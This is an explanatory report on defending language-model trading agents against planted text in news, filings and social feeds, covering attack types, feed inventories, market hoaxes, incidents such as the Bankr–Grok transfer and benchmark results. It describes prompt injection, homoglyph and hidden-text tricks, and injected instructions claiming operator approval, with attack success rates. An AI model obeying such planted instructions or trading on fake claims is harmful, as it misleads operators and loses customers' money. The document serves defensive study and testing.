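# Defending language-model trading agents against planted text in their news, filings and social feeds

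## How trading agents use news, and how planted text can steer them

A trading agent is software that uses a large language model to read market data and text and decide whether to buy, sell or hold a security, and often how much to trade. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The agent's text feeds are newswires, company filings, social posts, investor forums and ordinary web pages. Trading firms have used software to process news for decades, mostly to turn each article into a score. A language model can read the article itself, along with the day's prices and the account's holdings, and produce an order based on all of them.

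Anyone who can get a few sentences into one of those feeds can try to change an agent's order. Text that an attacker puts there for this purpose is called planted text. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a simple way to profit from it. The attacker sells a stock short (borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less), posts false bad news about the company, and buys the shares back after the agents have sold.

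### One decision, step by step

Wang and Saxena write the agent as a function, π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price), where m is the day's market data and x is the text. The position should close automatically at the take-profit price to lock in a gain, or at the stop-loss price to cap a loss.

Suppose an invented company, Tarnbrook Foods, trades at $40, and an agent with $20,000 in cash checks the stock every morning. Ordinary code first fetches the market data m, which consists of recent opening, high, low and closing prices, the volume, and indicators computed from these, such as moving averages. The same code also fetches the text x, which today consists of four headlines about Tarnbrook, a dozen social posts that mention its ticker and a paragraph from its latest filing.

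The code then combines the operator's trading policy, the figures, the current holdings, the available cash and the text from the feeds into one document, the model's context. Wang and Saxena built a simple test agent with 130 lines of Python around a single call to the model GPT-4o-mini. Its policy is to follow price trends and hold one position at a time, and the news goes into the prompt as free text.

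The model uses this context to produce a short structured answer, for instance to buy 300 shares, take profit at $46 and stop the loss at $37. Ordinary code then converts the answer into an order and sends it to the broker. Ordinary code also fetches the text and pastes it into the context, so the model only produces the answer. A defender can put fixed checks in this code that do not depend on how the model responds to a piece of text.

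Many designs are more elaborate. In the academic schemes that Wang and Saxena (2026) review in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, separate model calls act as analyst, researcher, manager and trader, each passing text to the next. Retail products mostly use tools instead. Through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI programs to outside services, the model requests quotes or account data, the reply is added to its context as text, and after several such rounds the model requests an order. The loop is the same, except that the model has some control over what it reads next.

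### Why instructions and news arrive as one stream

A language model receives its whole context, including its instructions and the news, as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes each new token of its answer from all the tokens before it, whatever their source. A human trader knows to treat the risk manual differently from the morning paper, but the model's input doesn't separate the two.

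Developers use special tokens to mark where the operator's instructions end and outside material begins, and they train the model to give the operator's text priority. But that priority is a learned tendency, and it can fail on wording that the training did not cover. Databases solved a similar problem by letting programmers send a command with a blank in it and send the value for the blank separately, so that the database never runs the value as a command. A standard language model has no equivalent way to guarantee that outside text won't act as an instruction. The operator also cannot stop the feed text from affecting the answer, because the agent reads the news to inform its answer.

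### Three kinds of planted text

Suppose that on genuine text alone the agent would hold Tarnbrook this morning, and that three attackers would each like a different result.

One of them posts a long comment about Tarnbrook's packaging plant on an investor forum. A sentence in the middle tells AI systems that their operator has already approved buying Tarnbrook, and specifies how much to buy. This is prompt injection, planted text that tries to give the model instructions. Security researchers call it indirect when it arrives through content that the model reads, as it does here. It works if the model treats the sentence as though the operator had written it. If the agent can use tools, the instruction need not concern a trade. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent that a customer connects to this US broker can read the account numbers, positions and order history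 of all the customer's accounts there, although it can trade in only one of them. An attacker could use an injected instruction to try to obtain that information.

Another attacker wants the agent to miss the news that Tarnbrook has just lost its largest customer. The attacker controls a site that republishes headlines and replaces the first "a" in "Tarnbrook" with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical on screen. People can still read the headline, but a program that searches for the company's name finds no match, and a model receives an unfamiliar string of tokens that it may not connect with the company. Hidden-text manipulation like this uses look-alike characters or invisible text that people do not notice but software still reads. Wang and Saxena describe an attack of this type by Rizvani and colleagues, who altered a single day of headlines with look-alike characters and hidden clauses.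 The category overlaps with the other two because an invisible clause can carry an instruction or a false claim.

The last attacker posts false news in ordinary language. For example, an account posing as a trade reporter claims that food-safety inspectors have closed Tarnbrook's main plant, and cites a person at the agency. The post contains only normal characters and nothing addressed to a machine. Some papers call this tactic information injection, and it is much older than language models. Wang and Saxena's point of comparison is the fake tweet from the hijacked Associated Press account that briefly sank the US market in 2013.

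False news can steer an agent that reads its input correctly and follows its operator's policy. Prompt injection, by contrast, succeeds when the agent departs from that policy, and disguised characters succeed when the software misreads the text. An agent that sells on the plant-closure story is treating news as evidence, as its policy requires, and a closed plant is evidence for selling. In Wang and Saxena's terms, the fake satisfies the agent's "input contract". A model that ignored every injected instruction would therefore still be exposed to false news, which changed decisions several times as often as injected instructions did in their tests.

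They go further and argue that no defence that looks only at content can tell a fabricated report from a genuine breaking one of the same shape. This seems right for a competent fake. If inspectors really do close the plant, the first true post could match the false one word for word, and the operator would want the agent to act on it. A content filter might catch a clumsy fake, such as one about a plant that Tarnbrook sold last year. To catch a competent one, a defender needs evidence from outside the text, such as proof of who published it, confirmation from a second source, or the behaviour of the price.

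### Measuring an attack and a defence

To tell whether planted text changed a decision, experimenters need a baseline, which is the decision the agent would have made on the same day without that text. They run the agent once on the genuine material to get the baseline, then again with the planted text added. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so two runs can differ even when the input is the same. Wang and Saxena ran their baselines at temperature 0, where the output hardly varies, and their attacks at 0.1. To check that this small difference did not change decisions by itself, they also ran the agent 150 times at 0.1 with no planted text, and the action and quantity never changed.

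The attack success rate is the share of trials in which planted text changes the decision. For a planted text *a* and R repeated runs, Wang and Saxena compute it as

ASR = (1/R) × (number of runs in which π(m, x with *a* added) differs from the baseline)

They compare only the action and the quantity, ignoring small shifts in the take-profit and stop-loss prices, and they count a change in any direction. Other studies count only changes to the action the attacker wanted. This choice affects both the numerator and the denominator of the resulting rate.

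For example, an attacker tries to make an agent sell Tarnbrook on each of 100 days. On 30 of them the baseline decision is already to sell, so the attack can flip the decision on only the other 70. It flips 28 of those, for an attack success rate of 40%. A study that divided by all 100 days would report 28% for the same agent and attack.

Now the operator installs a filter on the feed, and the flips fall from 28 to 7, a success rate of 10%. A filter that deleted all news would have cut them to zero, so the operator also needs to know the false-positive rate, the share of genuine items or unattacked decisions that a defence wrongly blocks or alters. If the filter blocked 40 of the 2,000 genuine items the agent received over the 100 days, the rate per item is 2%. If the operator reran the 100 days without any attack and losing those 40 items changed the agent's decision on 5 days, the rate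 per decision is 5%. The rate per decision is closer to a measure of how much the filter harms the operator's trading. Wang and Saxena want researchers to report attack success at a fixed false-positive rate, because the features that make a fake convincing, such as a named source or an urgent tone, are also common in real news, and a filter that reacts to them will block genuine items too.

### Who is using trading agents in late 2026

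Not all products called AI trading place orders themselves. In their review, Wang and Saxena distinguish trader agents, which execute buy, hold or sell decisions, from "alpha miners", which only look for predictive signals. A system that scores sentiment is an alpha miner. It reads a headline and outputs a number, for example between −1 and 1. Planted text can't make it place an order, but it can still distort the score and so affect the trades of any program that uses it. Rizvani and colleagues attacked a system of this kind, in which one trading rule used both a conventional price forecast and a language model's sentiment score. Some products fall between the two types and draft orders for a person to approve.

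Robinhood has published the most figures. On 27 May, Robinhood (2026) launched a stocks-only test version in which customers connect an outside agent to a separate account that they fund themselves. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. The total had passed 150,000 by 29 September, when Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app. On the 27 October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that trading through agents now worked inside the app and that customers held more than $250 million in agent accounts, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, and about $1,700 per account if the number of accounts has not grown since September.

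Robinhood says agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes this as agents "transacting", but looking up a quote also counts as using a tool. The figure is about 200 uses per account per day, which would fit programs that keep checking prices. The Information found that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research.

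The risk from planted text depends a good deal on whether a person sees the order before it is placed. Robinhood's built-in agents require approval for each trade by default, but the customer can switch this off. An outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to, and Robinhood states that it does not supervise or audit these agents. One of the company's suggested requests is to assess a stock using news, social sentiment and recent quotes, so an agent given that request will read text written by strangers.

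Interactive Brokers, another large US broker, began more cautiously. When it connected accounts to Claude in June 2026, every order needed the client's approval, as Chmiel (2026) reported in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*. On 21 October Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced Autonomous Trading, which drops that requirement for eligible clients. Under the conditions in Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, a client must first make at least ten trades over two weeks with manual approval. The AI then trades from a walled-off part of the account that holds only the cash the client has moved there, and it cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. Clients who keep the ordinary connection get draft orders and submit each one themselves.

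According to Roberts, the US brokerage app Public.com, eToro and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents. Charles Schwab is further behind. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reported in October that Schwab was running a limited trial of one AI model that cannot move client funds.

The sums are small so far, but agents at different brokers can read the same post within the same minute and react similarly. Wang and Saxena note in their review that in June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated trades by AI agents.

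## Listing the feeds and who can write to them

The first task in defending a trading agent is to list all the outside text that can reach the model's context. The surest way is to work backwards from a real decision. The operator of the Tarnbrook agent could print one morning's context and ask, for each headline, post and paragraph, who wrote it and who else could have put text in its place. The resulting list of writers is often longer than the list of services the operator pays for. For example, one "news" subscription may bundle a licensed wire with press releases and blogs, and almost anyone can write a blog.

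An attacker needs no access to the agent itself. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) study attacks on multi-agent trading systems. One of their two attackers only publishes text on the news sites and social platforms that the systems read. The table below covers eight common feeds from that attacker's point of view.

| Feed | Who can write to it | Cost to an attacker | How the agent receives it | How the attacker could profit |
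|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed newswire | The agency's journalists, and indirectly anyone whose claim they repeat | High for a break-in, close to nothing if an editor repeats a rumour | A paid feed of headlines and stories, usually tagged by company | Take a position in an index or large stock, then close it during the jump |
| Press-release wire | Client companies, and anyone who can pass for one | The distributor's fee and a convincing impersonation | Directly, or mixed in with news headlines | Sell one company's shares short before false bad news |
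| Regulatory filing | Anyone with filing credentials, including the company itself | Stolen credentials or an application under a false name | Whole documents, or passages that a search tool picks out | Buy shares before filing a false takeover bid, as happened with Avon in 2015 |
| Company site | The company's staff and contractors, or an intruder | A few dollars for a look-alike address, more for a break-in | A page that the agent or its code fetches | Trade the company's shares around a false announcement |
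| Social platform | Anyone with an account | Nothing for a post, a few dollars a month for a badge, far more for a hijacked official account | Recent posts that mention a ticker, or a sentiment score computed from them | Trade before the post spreads |
| Investor forum | Anyone with an account | Nothing, apart from time spent building a posting history | Posts and comments, often with vote counts | Buy a thinly traded stock, promote it and sell |
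| Open web | Anyone with a website | Hosting, plus work to rank high in search results | Pages that the agent finds through its own searches | Get the agent to pay the attacker directly, or to trade |
| Stored memory | The agent, using text it read earlier, and anyone who can edit the files | Nothing beyond one successful planting elsewhere | Notes that the software loads before later decisions | Trade ahead of a bias that repeats |

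These costs leave out the risk of prosecution, which is considerable for anyone who trades under their own name. They also don't account for publishers copying from one another. If a wire editor repeats a social post, the agent receives a stranger's words under the agency's name, in a feed that its operator trusts.

### Hoaxes that moved markets

In August 2000, a false press release took $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, a California technology company, in 16 minutes. According to a complaint by the US securities regulator, the SEC (2000), Mark Jakob wrote the release. He had recently worked for the press-release distributor Internet Wire. He had sold 3,000 Emulex shares short at about $80 and faced a loss of more than $97,000 after the price rose above $113. On the evening of 24 August, he emailed the release to Internet Wire under an alias, claiming to act for Emulex.

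Internet Wire published the false press release at 9:30 the next morning. It claimed that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounting, that the chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate a profit as a loss. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on the release, and Emulex's share price fell by almost $61 before Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29. The false claims had passed through two channels within an hour, and traders had more reason to trust the second.

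Jakob made over $54,000 by closing the short position, then bought 3,500 shares minutes later and made over $186,000 on the recovery. More than three-quarters of his profit came from buying while others were selling in a panic. An agent that sells on a false report can lose money as those sellers did, even if the price recovers within the hour.

Other attackers have taken over a trusted account. At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported two explosions at the White House. The major US indexes lost about 1% within minutes before recovering, and the public broadcaster KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly erased $136.5 billion from the S&P 500. The US Justice Department later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, over intrusions that included hijacking a prominent media organization's account in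 April 2013. The department's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed* describes their usual method as spear-phishing, or sending tailored emails that trick people into giving up their passwords.

DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reported that the false message never appeared on AP's own newswire. An agent reading only the newswire would not have seen the tweet's claim of an attack on the president. An inventory therefore needs separate lines for AP's newswire and its Twitter account, even though they share a publisher.

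In January 2024, attackers took over the SEC's X account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* describes how Eric Council Jr. printed a fake identity card and used it to persuade a phone shop employee to give him a SIM card for the phone number linked to the account. This gave Council the password-reset codes, which he passed to accomplices, one of whom posted in the name of the SEC's chairman that the agency had approved bitcoin exchange-traded funds. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC disowned the post. Council was sentenced to 14 months in prison. He admitted to receiving about $50,000 for SIM swapping, which gives a rough idea of what access to an official account can cost.

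Impersonation is much cheaper. In November 2022, someone paid $8 a month for a Twitter subscription that came with a blue check mark, named the account after the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Until that month, the check mark had meant that Twitter considered an account genuine. The company's shares fell sharply afterwards, but Mollman (2022) notes in *No, insulin is not free* that it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to the tweet. If an agent's software still treats the check mark as proof of identity, it can mistake an impostor with a paid subscription for the real company.

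On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon appeared on Facebook and soon reached Twitter accounts with millions of followers between them. A paid account called Bloomberg Feed, which had no connection with Bloomberg News, posted it. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% and quickly rebounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The origin of the image and the motive for posting it remained unclear.

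The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025 moved far more money, and it probably started with a misreading of an interview. At about 8:30 that morning, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether President Trump would consider pausing new tariffs for 90 days. Hassett answered only that the president would decide. According to the NPR report *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (Michigan Public, 2025), an X account called Hammer Capital, with just over 1,100 followers, posted at about 10:11 that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. Within about two minutes, the account Walter Bloomberg, which has more than 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim. CNBC then put it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC. US stocks swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18.

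Euronews (2025) found that Walter Bloomberg's post named Reuters as its source, while Reuters said its headline came from CNBC. CNBC would not say where it got the claim. An agent that counted outlets could have found three apparent confirmations without finding anyone who had checked the claim with the White House. For a few minutes, a licensed newswire also carried a claim that seems to have started with a small social account, which weakens the distinction between open and trusted feeds.

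Checking whether the claims were plausible would not have helped much in the bitcoin and tariff cases, because both soon came true. The SEC approved bitcoin funds the day after the hack, and Trump paused most of the new tariffs two days after the false headline.

Most of these hoaxes influenced people and older trading algorithms rather than language-model agents. Traders on the New York Stock Exchange floor cheered the tariff headline. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the headline also set off high-frequency trading programs. The hoaxes are good evidence of how false text enters each channel, but not of how a current agent would respond. When Wang and Saxena replayed four of them to three recent models, the responses varied by model and by hoax.

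### Attacks and losses involving AI agents

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported two live campaigns that used web pages to target AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them, then hid instructions from people by placing them off-screen or in metadata meant for machines. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying a cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking crypto portfolios, and told agents to treat the fake site as authoritative.

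Zscaler then ran its own agent against the sites with 26 different models, and four made the fraudulent payment. In the DeBank test, two models rated the fake site as legitimate without the real site for comparison, but none did when Zscaler supplied it. These results come from a sandbox, so they don't show how many agents the live sites fooled. Neither campaign tried to influence a trade, but a trading agent that looks up a portfolio service could easily land on a page like the fake DeBank one.

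The clearest documented loss through a social feed came on 4 May 2026 and involved two AI systems. Bankr, a crypto service, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. An X user got Grok to write a transfer instruction, and Bankr then sent the attacker tokens worth about $174,000. The user did this with Morse code, according to a report listed by the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures. In a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's team attributed the loss to prompt injection. Bankr acted on another model's output, so an inventory should also include messages from other agents and the feeds those agents read.

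The crypto commentary bot AIXBT lost money through its control panel rather than through a news or social feed. On 18 March 2025 an attacker reportedly got into the bot's dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts, after which it sent away 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,000, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*. The team paused the dashboard and moved its keys, as reported in The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). Na and colleagues fairly cite this loss as an example of adversarial inputs steering a deployed agent, but filtering the bot's feeds would not have stopped it. The inventory therefore also needs to list the control panel and any other place where the agent accepts instructions, with the names of the people who can log in.

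A social media post can cause a trading agent to lose money even when no one is attacking it. In February 2026, a user on social media asked the crypto trading bot Lobstar Wilde for a small donation, and the bot sent the user its entire holding of a memecoin, worth $441,000. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) classifies this as a malfunction. It still belongs in a defender's assessment because a stranger's post was enough to trigger an irreversible payment.

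All three losses were transfers of crypto. None involved a stock-trading agent that read a false report and placed a bad order. Such a loss would be much harder to notice than a missing wallet balance, because it would look like many other losing trades. Wang and Saxena similarly argue that losses from poisoned memory look like ordinary market noise.

### What published trading designs check

Wang and Saxena reviewed academic designs for trading agents to see how often developers build in checks on their feeds, which is hard to tell from incidents. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of 127 candidate papers, read 40 in full and kept the 15 that described a system making its own trading decisions in enough detail to rate. They used a fixed checklist to give each design no, partial or full credit on nine measures, four covering its behaviour in a market shock and five its security.

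Fourteen of the 15 designs take news as an input. A design could earn credit for protecting its sources by recording provenance (verifiable evidence of who published an item), requiring corroboration from a second source, combining inputs through a structured method such as voting, or restricting the agent to selected inputs. Full credit required both provenance and corroboration, and none of the 15 papers describes either.

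Seven designs earned no credit for source protection. Six earned partial credit for methods such as voting, ranking or debate among agents, and two earned it for using curated or simulated inputs. Wang and Saxena argue that debate and a mix of inputs mainly filter out noise and disagreement, so a plausible false report can still get through.

Across all five security measures, the designs earned full credit in 9 of 75 ratings, each time because the design lacked the part that an attacker would target. Three designs, for instance, score well on memory attacks because they have no long-term memory that updates itself. The designs did worse on market shocks, earning full credit in none of the 60 ratings. No paper describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to answer, or a hard limit on positions that the model cannot override.

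The individual ratings deserve some caution, because when Wang and Saxena had a language model assess the same papers, its judgements differed from theirs 53% of the time. The absence of provenance and corroboration is probably a more reliable finding than any single score, since it depends less on how a rater weighs a feature that a paper only partly describes.

A paper can also differ from the software released with it, so Wang and Saxena audited the seven designs with released code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed each release three times using the same checklist and cited a file and line for every judgement. Pattern searches separately checked the code that submits orders, runs programs, stores data or limits risk. The three runs agreed on 56 of the 63 ratings, but the ratings for the code matched those for the papers on only 39. Most of the mismatches rated the code better than the paper,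 often because the code had no way to place an order. The code was rated worse in three cases, all for QuantAgent, whose release lacks the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a total loss limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field the model fills in as part of its report. FinAgent contains a stop-loss strategy, but the main program never uses it.

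Two releases run code written by the model directly on the operator's computer. ContestTrade does this in its default stock-selection tool, and FinRobot's default assistants do it without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) or human approval. The model reads news and social posts in the same context in which it uses these tools, so an instruction planted in a headline could lead it to write a harmful program, which the software would then run. The damage could go well beyond a bad trade, because the program could read files or passwords on the same computer.

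Memory is the other weak point. FinMem, FinAgent, FinRobot and TradingAgents all save material to disk and reuse it without checking it. TradingAgents adds text written by the model to a log of past decisions, and the model can reproduce the marker that separates entries. An attacker could use planted text to make the model log a decision the agent never made, along with a false lesson for later runs. Deleting the original post would not remove that record. In FinMem and FinAgent, anyone who can alter the memory files can also make the computer run code when the agent loads them.

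A product may have a control that its paper does not describe, and Wang and Saxena acknowledge this about their ratings. The released programs are research prototypes that produce decisions or run historical tests, so their developers had less reason to write limits for live orders. Brokers can also add controls that a paper on the model would not mention. Robinhood, for example, lets a customer's outside agent trade only in a separate account that the customer funds. The findings apply most directly to people who build on the published code, and TradingAgents alone has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone who connects TradingAgents to a brokerage account has to add order limits and should list its decision log as a feed.

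## Measuring how far false news moves the agent's trades

After listing the feeds and their writers, a defender still needs to measure how much a planted item would change the agent's orders. In the largest experiment on this, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena planted text in the news read by a simple trading agent and recorded about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. In the main test, false news changed 62% of the decisions, while prompt injection changed 14%. The agent made only simulated trades, using historical prices.

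### How the benchmark worked

The agent was the 130-line program built around GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024. Wang and Saxena chose this class of model because retail users run an agent on many stocks every day and need each decision to cost almost nothing. They also expect a slower model to answer too late for the news to be useful. The stocks ranged from Apple and Microsoft to smaller companies such as Lumentum, which makes optical components.

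The agent owned no shares at the start of the main test, so "hold" meant doing nothing. When it read only genuine text, it chose to buy five of the stocks and hold on the other ten.

The main test used 25 pieces of false news, five for each of five techniques, and 20 instruction-style texts in four groups. It ran each text ten times on each stock, for 3,750 runs with false news and 3,000 with instructions.

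| Planted text | What it contained | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| False news: fabricated fact | One concrete claim, such as the chief executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| False news: fake indicator panel | Invented technical signals that point to a rising price | 64.8% |
| False news: fake agreement | Several invented sources that reach the same conclusion | 61.6% |
| False news: selective evidence | A few hand-picked facts and a request to decide on those alone | 52.5% |
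| False news: mood | A claim that sentiment has turned, with no specific facts | 50.7% |
| Instructions: claimed authority | Text that claims a role with power over the agent | 22.8% |
| Instructions: changed task | Text that tries to replace the agent's instructions | 16.9% |
| Instructions: lifted limits | Text that tries to switch off the agent's trading rules | 8.9% |
| Instructions: misused tools | Text that tries to make the agent misuse its tools | 6.7% |

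Most of the changes were large. In 95% of the successful runs, the agent switched to a different action, such as from hold to sell. In the rest, it changed the order by at least 67 shares.

### How solid the gap is

This agent has no tools, so the texts about misusing tools could not work as intended. Without them, the average for injected instructions rises to 16%. Wang and Saxena treat the resulting ratio of 3.8 to 1 as the conservative estimate. The selective-evidence texts are also borderline, because they include an instruction about which facts to use. Leaving them out would raise the false-news average to 64%, so the gap doesn't depend on how they are classified.

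Randomness in the model's answers doesn't explain the changes either, since the agent never changed its decision in 150 control runs with no added text. But Wang and Saxena acknowledge that appending any block of text might change some decisions, and a neutral block would have been a better comparison.

The results for individual stocks suggest some decisions were easy to change. Injected instructions changed between 36% and 54% of decisions on Amazon, Netflix and Nebius, a cloud-computing company, but an average of less than 6% on the other 12 stocks. Amazon, Netflix and Nebius accounted for about two-thirds of all the decisions changed by injected instructions, and were also the three stocks most exposed to false news. The agent may have been close to trading them anyway, so that almost any extra text was enough to change its decision.

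The effect of prompt injection could be higher than 14%, because the instructions were fixed texts that weren't adapted to this agent, and a determined attacker would keep trying new ones. Wang and Saxena also placed the planted text under a marker labelling it as adversarial. In a smaller test with 12 event posts and three stocks, false news changed 34% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions with the marker and 60% when it appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. That test covered only false news, so the effect of removing the marker from injected instructions is unknown.

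### The agent's baseline decision

False news changed between 34% of decisions (on Microsoft) and 87% (on Amazon), a wider range than the one between the weakest and strongest techniques. Wang and Saxena attribute much of the variation between stocks to what the agent would have decided without the false news. On average, false news changed 68% of decisions on stocks the agent would have held and 48% on those it would have bought.

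The effect of planted text depends on the agent's baseline decision. Fake indicator panels changed 91% of decisions when the agent was going to hold, but only 12% when it was going to buy, because signals of a rising price agree with a decision to buy. Fabricated facts had the opposite pattern, changing 69% of hold decisions and all buy decisions. A report of an executive's arrest is a good reason to cancel a purchase, but an agent that owns no shares and has no plan to buy may have no reason to act on it.

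A stock's exposure therefore changes with the agent's view of it. The agent rated Amazon and Tesla as holds in the main test and as buys in another test that used a different date. A defender's list of vulnerable companies could therefore be wrong a month later.

Wang and Saxena also tried eight attacks on five stocks while the agent owned shares. The success rate fell to 0%, from 58% when the agent owned none. They do not count this as resistance, because the agent chose to sell even without an attack, so a bearish report could not change its action.

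The operator's trading policy had a large effect too. Ten event posts on five stocks changed 70% of decisions when the prompt called for aggressive trading, 55% in a medium setting and 28% in a conservative one. In the conservative setting, the attacks never worked on the three stocks the agent would have held, but they changed 70% of decisions on the two it would have bought. A cautious prompt is therefore an easy way to stop false news from starting a trade, but it doesn't protect purchases the agent has already planned, and it will also make the agent act less often on genuine news.

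### Which events worked

In a separate test, Wang and Saxena used 22 short posts about specific events, running each three times on all 15 stocks. They chose events that have historically moved prices by about 2% or more and that someone could plausibly fake in a social post. The average success rate in each of the seven categories was:

- regulatory and legal events, 67%
- governance, insider purchases and reports by short sellers, 64%
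- corporate actions such as takeovers and share buybacks, 58%
- market structure, such as unusual options trading, 54%
- economic and geopolitical news, 49%
- earnings, analyst ratings and operations, 46%
- general stories about a stock's momentum or decline, 26%

These averages are only a rough guide to what to verify first, because effects vary widely within a category. Among regulatory stories, a rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, while a report of an SEC investigation changed 29%.

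False good news usually worked more often than comparable bad news. A false report of strong earnings worked 71% of the time, compared with 22% for one of weak earnings. A friendly takeover rumour worked 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a report that the Justice Department would block a merger. Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to the agent's starting position. It held no shares, so it could buy on good news but often did nothing on bad news. An agent with a full portfolio might show a different pattern.

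Successful attacks usually moved the agent in the intended direction. Of 543 successful attacks in this test, 474 produced the action that the post was meant to cause. In another 60, bad news made the agent cancel a purchase instead of selling, which was still the direction the attacker wanted. Only nine moved the agent in the opposite direction. The vague stories about momentum or decline were much less predictable, producing the intended action in about half of their successes.

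### Named sources and urgent words

Two fabricated facts worked every time on all 15 stocks. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Neither named the company, so the agent had to infer it from where the item appeared. Wang and Saxena therefore repeated the test with the ticker written into the text, and both facts still worked in every run.

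Wang and Saxena then edited individual features of five false reports to see which ones mattered. Removing either the named source or the urgent framing from the arrest report cut success from 100% to 0%. Hedges such as calling a report unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%, while length made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility instead of checking the claim.

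The evidence for this is thin. The test ran each version of a report five times, on one stock per report, for a total of 175 calls. The drop to zero comes from one report about one company. Even if the five runs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%. The model's output hardly varies at a temperature of 0.1, so the runs were probably far from independent, and each version is closer to one observation repeated five times.

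Removing a source can also change what a report claims. An arrest by federal investigators implies a criminal case, while an unattributed line about an arrest could be gossip. The result gives operators a good reason to try the same edits on their own agents, but it doesn't show that unsourced reports are harmless in general.

### Wrong companies and crowded feeds

The agent's decisions depended on which company a report was about. Wang and Saxena took reports naming Apple, Tesla or Amazon and placed them, unchanged, in the news for six other companies. The reports changed only 7% of decisions, all of them about related companies. Reports about any of the three sometimes changed decisions about Nvidia, and reports about Amazon sometimes changed decisions about Google.

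Because the agent ignores news about the wrong company, an attacker must write a separate post for each target, which takes little effort with a language model. An operator who replaces the model or trains it further should check that it still ignores such news.

Wang and Saxena added 12, 60, 120 or 240 other headlines to the feed for Apple, Google and Nvidia, and the planted claim still succeeded in all 60 runs. They conclude that limiting the number of items in a feed won't stop the attack. However, the added headlines came from a pool of 12 invented ones about the wider economy, and none contradicted the false claim. The planted item was also always in the context. In a real system, a search or ranking step might leave it out, and genuine reports about the same company might contradict it.

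### Three newer models and four old hoaxes

GPT-4o-mini was two years old when the benchmark appeared. In September 2026, Wang and Saxena tested three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, for their review of trading designs. In each case, a model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase or Exxon Mobil and chose one order. The price had moved between −6% and +6% over the previous five minutes, and the position was either new or 3% below its purchase price. Half of the cases included an invented, unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounting.

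DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the SEC headline, and Luna sold in 77%, each time selling all or nearly all of the shares. Without a headline, Luna never traded, while the other two sometimes sold after a sharp fall. Other invented headlines, about a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation, also led DeepSeek and Luna to sell in most cases. The SEC headline named no source, so a missing source did not protect these models in the way the arrest test might suggest.

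They also replayed four of the historical hoaxes, with each model answering 162 times per hoax. All three models sold every time on the fake Emulex press release, which Wang and Saxena had rewritten to name the stock in the test. The other hoaxes divided them:

| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | Sold in 100% | Sold in 100% | Sold in 100% |
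| AP tweet, 2013, with the president's name removed | Almost always held | Sold in 99% | Sold in 96% |
| Pentagon explosion report, 2023 | Almost always held | Sold in 99% | Sold in 90% |
| Eli Lilly insulin tweet, 2022 | Sold in 0% | Sold in 25% | Sold in 97% |

Luna held in 318 of its 324 answers on the AP and Pentagon hoaxes, and in 307 of them it wrote that the report needed confirmation. An operator would want this response, but Luna did not give it consistently. It sold on the Emulex release every time and on most of the SEC headlines, although neither had any confirmation. This may be because Luna is more cautious about dramatic public events than about accounting trouble at a company, but the test did not separate the subject of a report from its source or style.

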